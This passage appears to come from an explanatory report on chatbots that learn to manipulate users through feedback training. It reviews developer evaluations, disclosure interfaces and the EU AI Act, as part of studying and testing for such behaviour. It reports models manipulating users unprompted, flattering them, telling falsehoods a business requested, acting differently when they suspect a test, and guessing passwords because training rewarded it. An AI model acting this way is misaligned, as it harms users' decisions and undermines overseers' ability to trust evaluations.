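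On a scale from 0 to 100, people who didn't see the disclosures moved 15.3 points toward the harmful belief, and people who did moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points, with a margin of error of about 4. People who saw the disclosures confronted the chatbot about its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages. They were about six times as likely to dispute what it said.

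The chatbot reported which tactic it was using before it wrote each reply, so the interface didn't have to detect tactics itself. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.35 to 0.49). An AI classifier, which a real product would have to rely on, hardly agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11).

Nobody in the study used an honest chatbot, so we can't tell whether the disclosures would also make people reject good advice, especially if many of the tags were wrong. People who had just read what the chatbot wanted them to believe may also have been reluctant to admit that it had influenced them. The study measured beliefs only once afterward, and it didn't test which part of the interface caused the effect.

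The disclosures also changed people's ratings. On seven-point scales, agreement that the chatbot had good intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5, and agreement that its advice was biased rose from 4.3 to 5.6. People also rated the advice less helpful. A developer who collected ratings with such an interface would therefore get a signal against manipulation that ordinary ratings lack. Training on those ratings would still reward any tactic the interface failed to flag.

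## What do AI developers and regulators test for?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic test whether someone could deliberately use their models to manipulate people. They also test whether the models manipulate people without being asked, which is how manipulation learned from feedback would appear, but most of these tests use simulated users. European law can apply to both kinds of manipulation, though proving a violation requires evidence of what people would otherwise have decided.

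### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the rules it uses to decide whether a powerful model is safe to release. The framework defines "critical capability levels", abilities that could lead to severe harm unless the company adds protections. In the current version (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm.

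Google DeepMind classifies manipulation as a misuse risk, meaning that the danger comes from a person who exploits the model. Its threshold wasn't designed to catch a model that had picked up a manipulative habit from its users' ratings. The company calls the threshold exploratory and expects to revise it. In April 2026 it introduced a lower tier of thresholds for significant but not severe harm. That tier covers biological, chemical and other weapons, and models that might undermine human control, but not manipulation.

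Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the first results. In a study of 610 people in the UK, 421 talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them and had a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The other 189 read cards with common arguments. Akbulut and colleagues later used the same method on a larger scale. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behavior more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company concluded that the model had not reached the threshold or come near the lower "alert" level that prompts a closer look.

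The comparison with the older model could easily have missed an increase smaller than about 10 percentage points. By the earlier sample-size formula, that is the smallest difference the study could reliably detect on an outcome that half of people show, even if 421 people had talked to each model.

A second test counted manipulative cues in conversations with a simulated user who had a decision to make. Gemini 3 Pro used more of these cues than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether the researchers gave the models a position to promote or told them only to help the user decide. Google DeepMind saw no sign that the extra cues made the model more effective, and said it would keep monitoring the behavior and look for ways to reduce it.

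This is the most interesting result in the report for feedback training, because a model had become more manipulative without anyone telling it to. Google DeepMind did not say how large the increase was or what caused it. Feedback training could have contributed, but so could any other change between the two models. The result also had little influence on the release decision, because the company relies mainly on the human study to judge whether a model has reached the threshold.

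Neither test shows whether the model would refuse a harmful request. King says that Google DeepMind tests its safeguards separately. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) asked recent models to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalization. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. So a model can fall below a threshold for manipulative ability and still readily comply with requests for harmful persuasion.

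### Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns

Anthropic assesses manipulation under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it meets legal requirements, rather than under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, explains the framework's two tiers. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the groundwork for an influence campaign that would normally take several skilled groups. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their awareness.

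To test this, Anthropic gives the model tools for creating accounts, posting and tracking results on simulated social media platforms. The model runs a campaign lasting several simulated weeks, while the platforms ban some of its accounts and limit how often it can post. In one test, the campaign aims to lower turnout for a political candidate, and in the other, to inflame divisions between demographic groups. Anthropic uses a version of the model with less refusal training, because the released version refuses these tasks.

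That version of Mythos 5.1 had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on the two campaigns, compared with 24.0 and 23.5 for Mythos 5. The new scores fall within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive. The model scored close to the top of the scale, so the test could no longer distinguish levels of ability. Claude also played the people the model was trying to influence, so the test can't show whether a real person would come to trust the model or keep a changed belief afterward.

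Both objections are sound, but they would apply equally to any future model that scores well, so this test can't show that a model has reached Tier 2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's next model, thezvi asks what results would have changed the company's mind about its biology and cybersecurity thresholds. The same question applies here. Anthropic says it is building a more realistic test. Google DeepMind's study used real people, unlike Anthropic's test, but each person had only one conversation, which is too short for the relationships that Tier 2 describes.

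### Tests of ordinary behavior

Anthropic's automated audit comes closer to testing for manipulation that nobody asked for. In about 4,100 sessions per model, an "investigator" model puts the target model in a simulated situation, and a judge model scores the target on several dozen behaviors. These behaviors include deceiving a user without being told to, agreeing or praising too much, encouraging delusions, and leaving out facts the user would clearly find important.

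Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier Claude models and scored about the same on most other measures of misleading users. In other tests, Anthropic found that the model was more willing than recent ones to say something it knew was false when a business told it to, if it judged the harm to be low. Reducing sycophancy can also have drawbacks. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than its predecessor but slightly more often discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.

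The company lists several limitations of the audit. The situations differ from real use, most are in English, and few involve very long interactions. The scores depend on the mix of scenarios, so they are useful for comparing models but don't show how often users encounter the behavior. An earlier Claude model, Mythos 5, judged Mythos 5.1. If training had taught successive Claude models to treat some pleasant form of steering users as good service, the judge might not flag it.

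Models also increasingly recognize that they are being tested. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, though so far this had only modest effects on its behavior. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real settings harder to predict. A manipulative habit might still appear in tests, since a model that treats flattery as helpful has no reason to hold it back. But if training has also taught the model to be more careful when a conversation looks like a test, tests will understate the habit.

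Some problems were found only when people read conversations on a particular subject. In mental health conversations, Mythos 5.1 sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief or validated a user's fears about seeking help, though always in replies that also discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support. Anthropic partly fixed the problem in its own chat app by changing the standing instructions, and encouraged other companies that build on the model to add similar safeguards. In conversations about eating disorders, the model had become less likely to promise to always be available or to present itself as a confidant. Such promises could make someone dependent on a chatbot.

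OpenAI has moved further away from testing for persuasion as a dangerous ability. Its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, listed persuasion among the risks that could hold back a release. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and said it would instead address it through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. But after the GPT-4o incident, it began testing for sycophancy. The GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, reported sycophancy results from test conversations and early measurements of real use. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests.

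### What does Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibit?

Article 5 bans certain uses of AI outright, and its first item concerns manipulation. A system breaks this ban only if it meets three conditions:

- **Technique:** it uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
- **Distorted behavior:** its aim or effect is to appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, which leads them to decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
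- **Significant harm:** the decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It has similar conditions on behavior and harm but doesn't require a manipulative technique. Both bans took effect in February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

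Despite the word "purposefully", the ban may cover a model that learned to manipulate by accident. The second condition covers effects as well as aims, and the Act's preamble says that nobody need have intended the harm. Guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025 add that the ban can apply even if the provider didn't intend the system to manipulate people, and they mention feedback training as one way a system might learn to do so. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could read the law more narrowly.

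The fitness-tracker chatbot would probably meet the first two conditions, since it used manipulative tactics and changed what people chose. But losing $130 on a tracker that never arrives probably isn't significant harm for most buyers. The therapy chatbot that encouraged a pharmacist to steal and sell medication would be much more likely to fall under the ban if it did this to a real person. Small harms may also together count as significant, because the preamble includes harms that accumulate over time.

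The second condition is the hardest to prove, because it depends on what someone would otherwise have decided. A regulator would need an experiment with a control group, or a company's comparison of two versions of its product. Meta's trial of training on heart reactions had the right design but didn't measure decisions.

### The EU code of practice

Other parts of the AI Act require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale, or "systemic", risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 and signed by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, describes one way to comply. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

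The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It highlights conversations with several exchanges and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Anthropic's two tiers fit this description closely because they cover organized campaigns. A sales habit that a chatbot picked up from thumbs-up ratings would reach a large population, but it probably wouldn't count as strategic.

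The code lets companies choose their own methods, including simulations and studies with people, so companies that all report on "harmful manipulation" may have measured quite different things.

### Which tests would detect accidental manipulation?

| Test | Told to manipulate or persuade? | Who talks to the model | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's human study | Yes | Real people | One conversation |
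| Google DeepMind's count of cues | With and without | Mostly simulated users | One conversation |
| Anthropic's influence campaigns | Yes | Simulated public | Several simulated weeks |
| Anthropic's automated audit | In some scenarios | Simulated users | Few very long interactions |

Suppose training on users' ratings has taught a chatbot to reassure people who worry about their gambling. The human study and the influence campaigns would probably miss this, because they measure what a model can do when given a goal. The uninstructed half of Google DeepMind's cue count could find it if the simulated users included gamblers and the cues included false reassurance. Anthropic's audit could find it as sycophancy. If the chatbot reassured only gamblers with a certain trait, as the models trained by Williams and colleagues did, both tests would also have to include users with that trait.

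A developer could make the uninstructed test more useful by running it just before and just after the feedback stage of training. This would separate the effect of feedback from everything else that changes between one model and the next. Detecting a doubling of the 1.9% rate that Akbulut and colleagues found in uninstructed replies would take only about 1,200 independent replies from each version. Running the same comparison with real people would cost more, but it would show whether the change affected their decisions.

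Developers can also check what training rewards while it is still running. During the training of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic staff reading the model's attempts at computer tasks noticed that some tasks showed a login screen without supplying a password. Training was rewarding the model for guessing one. The company then built tasks to test for this habit and found that every released Claude model it tested tried to guess passwords every time. A wider review flagged about half of Anthropic's computer-use tasks as rewarding such shortcuts or leaving room for them, and the company removed those tasks from future training until it could fix them.

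The same approach would work for human feedback. Reviewers would read the conversations that users rated highest and ask how the model got those ratings. However, a guessed password is much easier to spot than something like the booking model's remarks about the weather.
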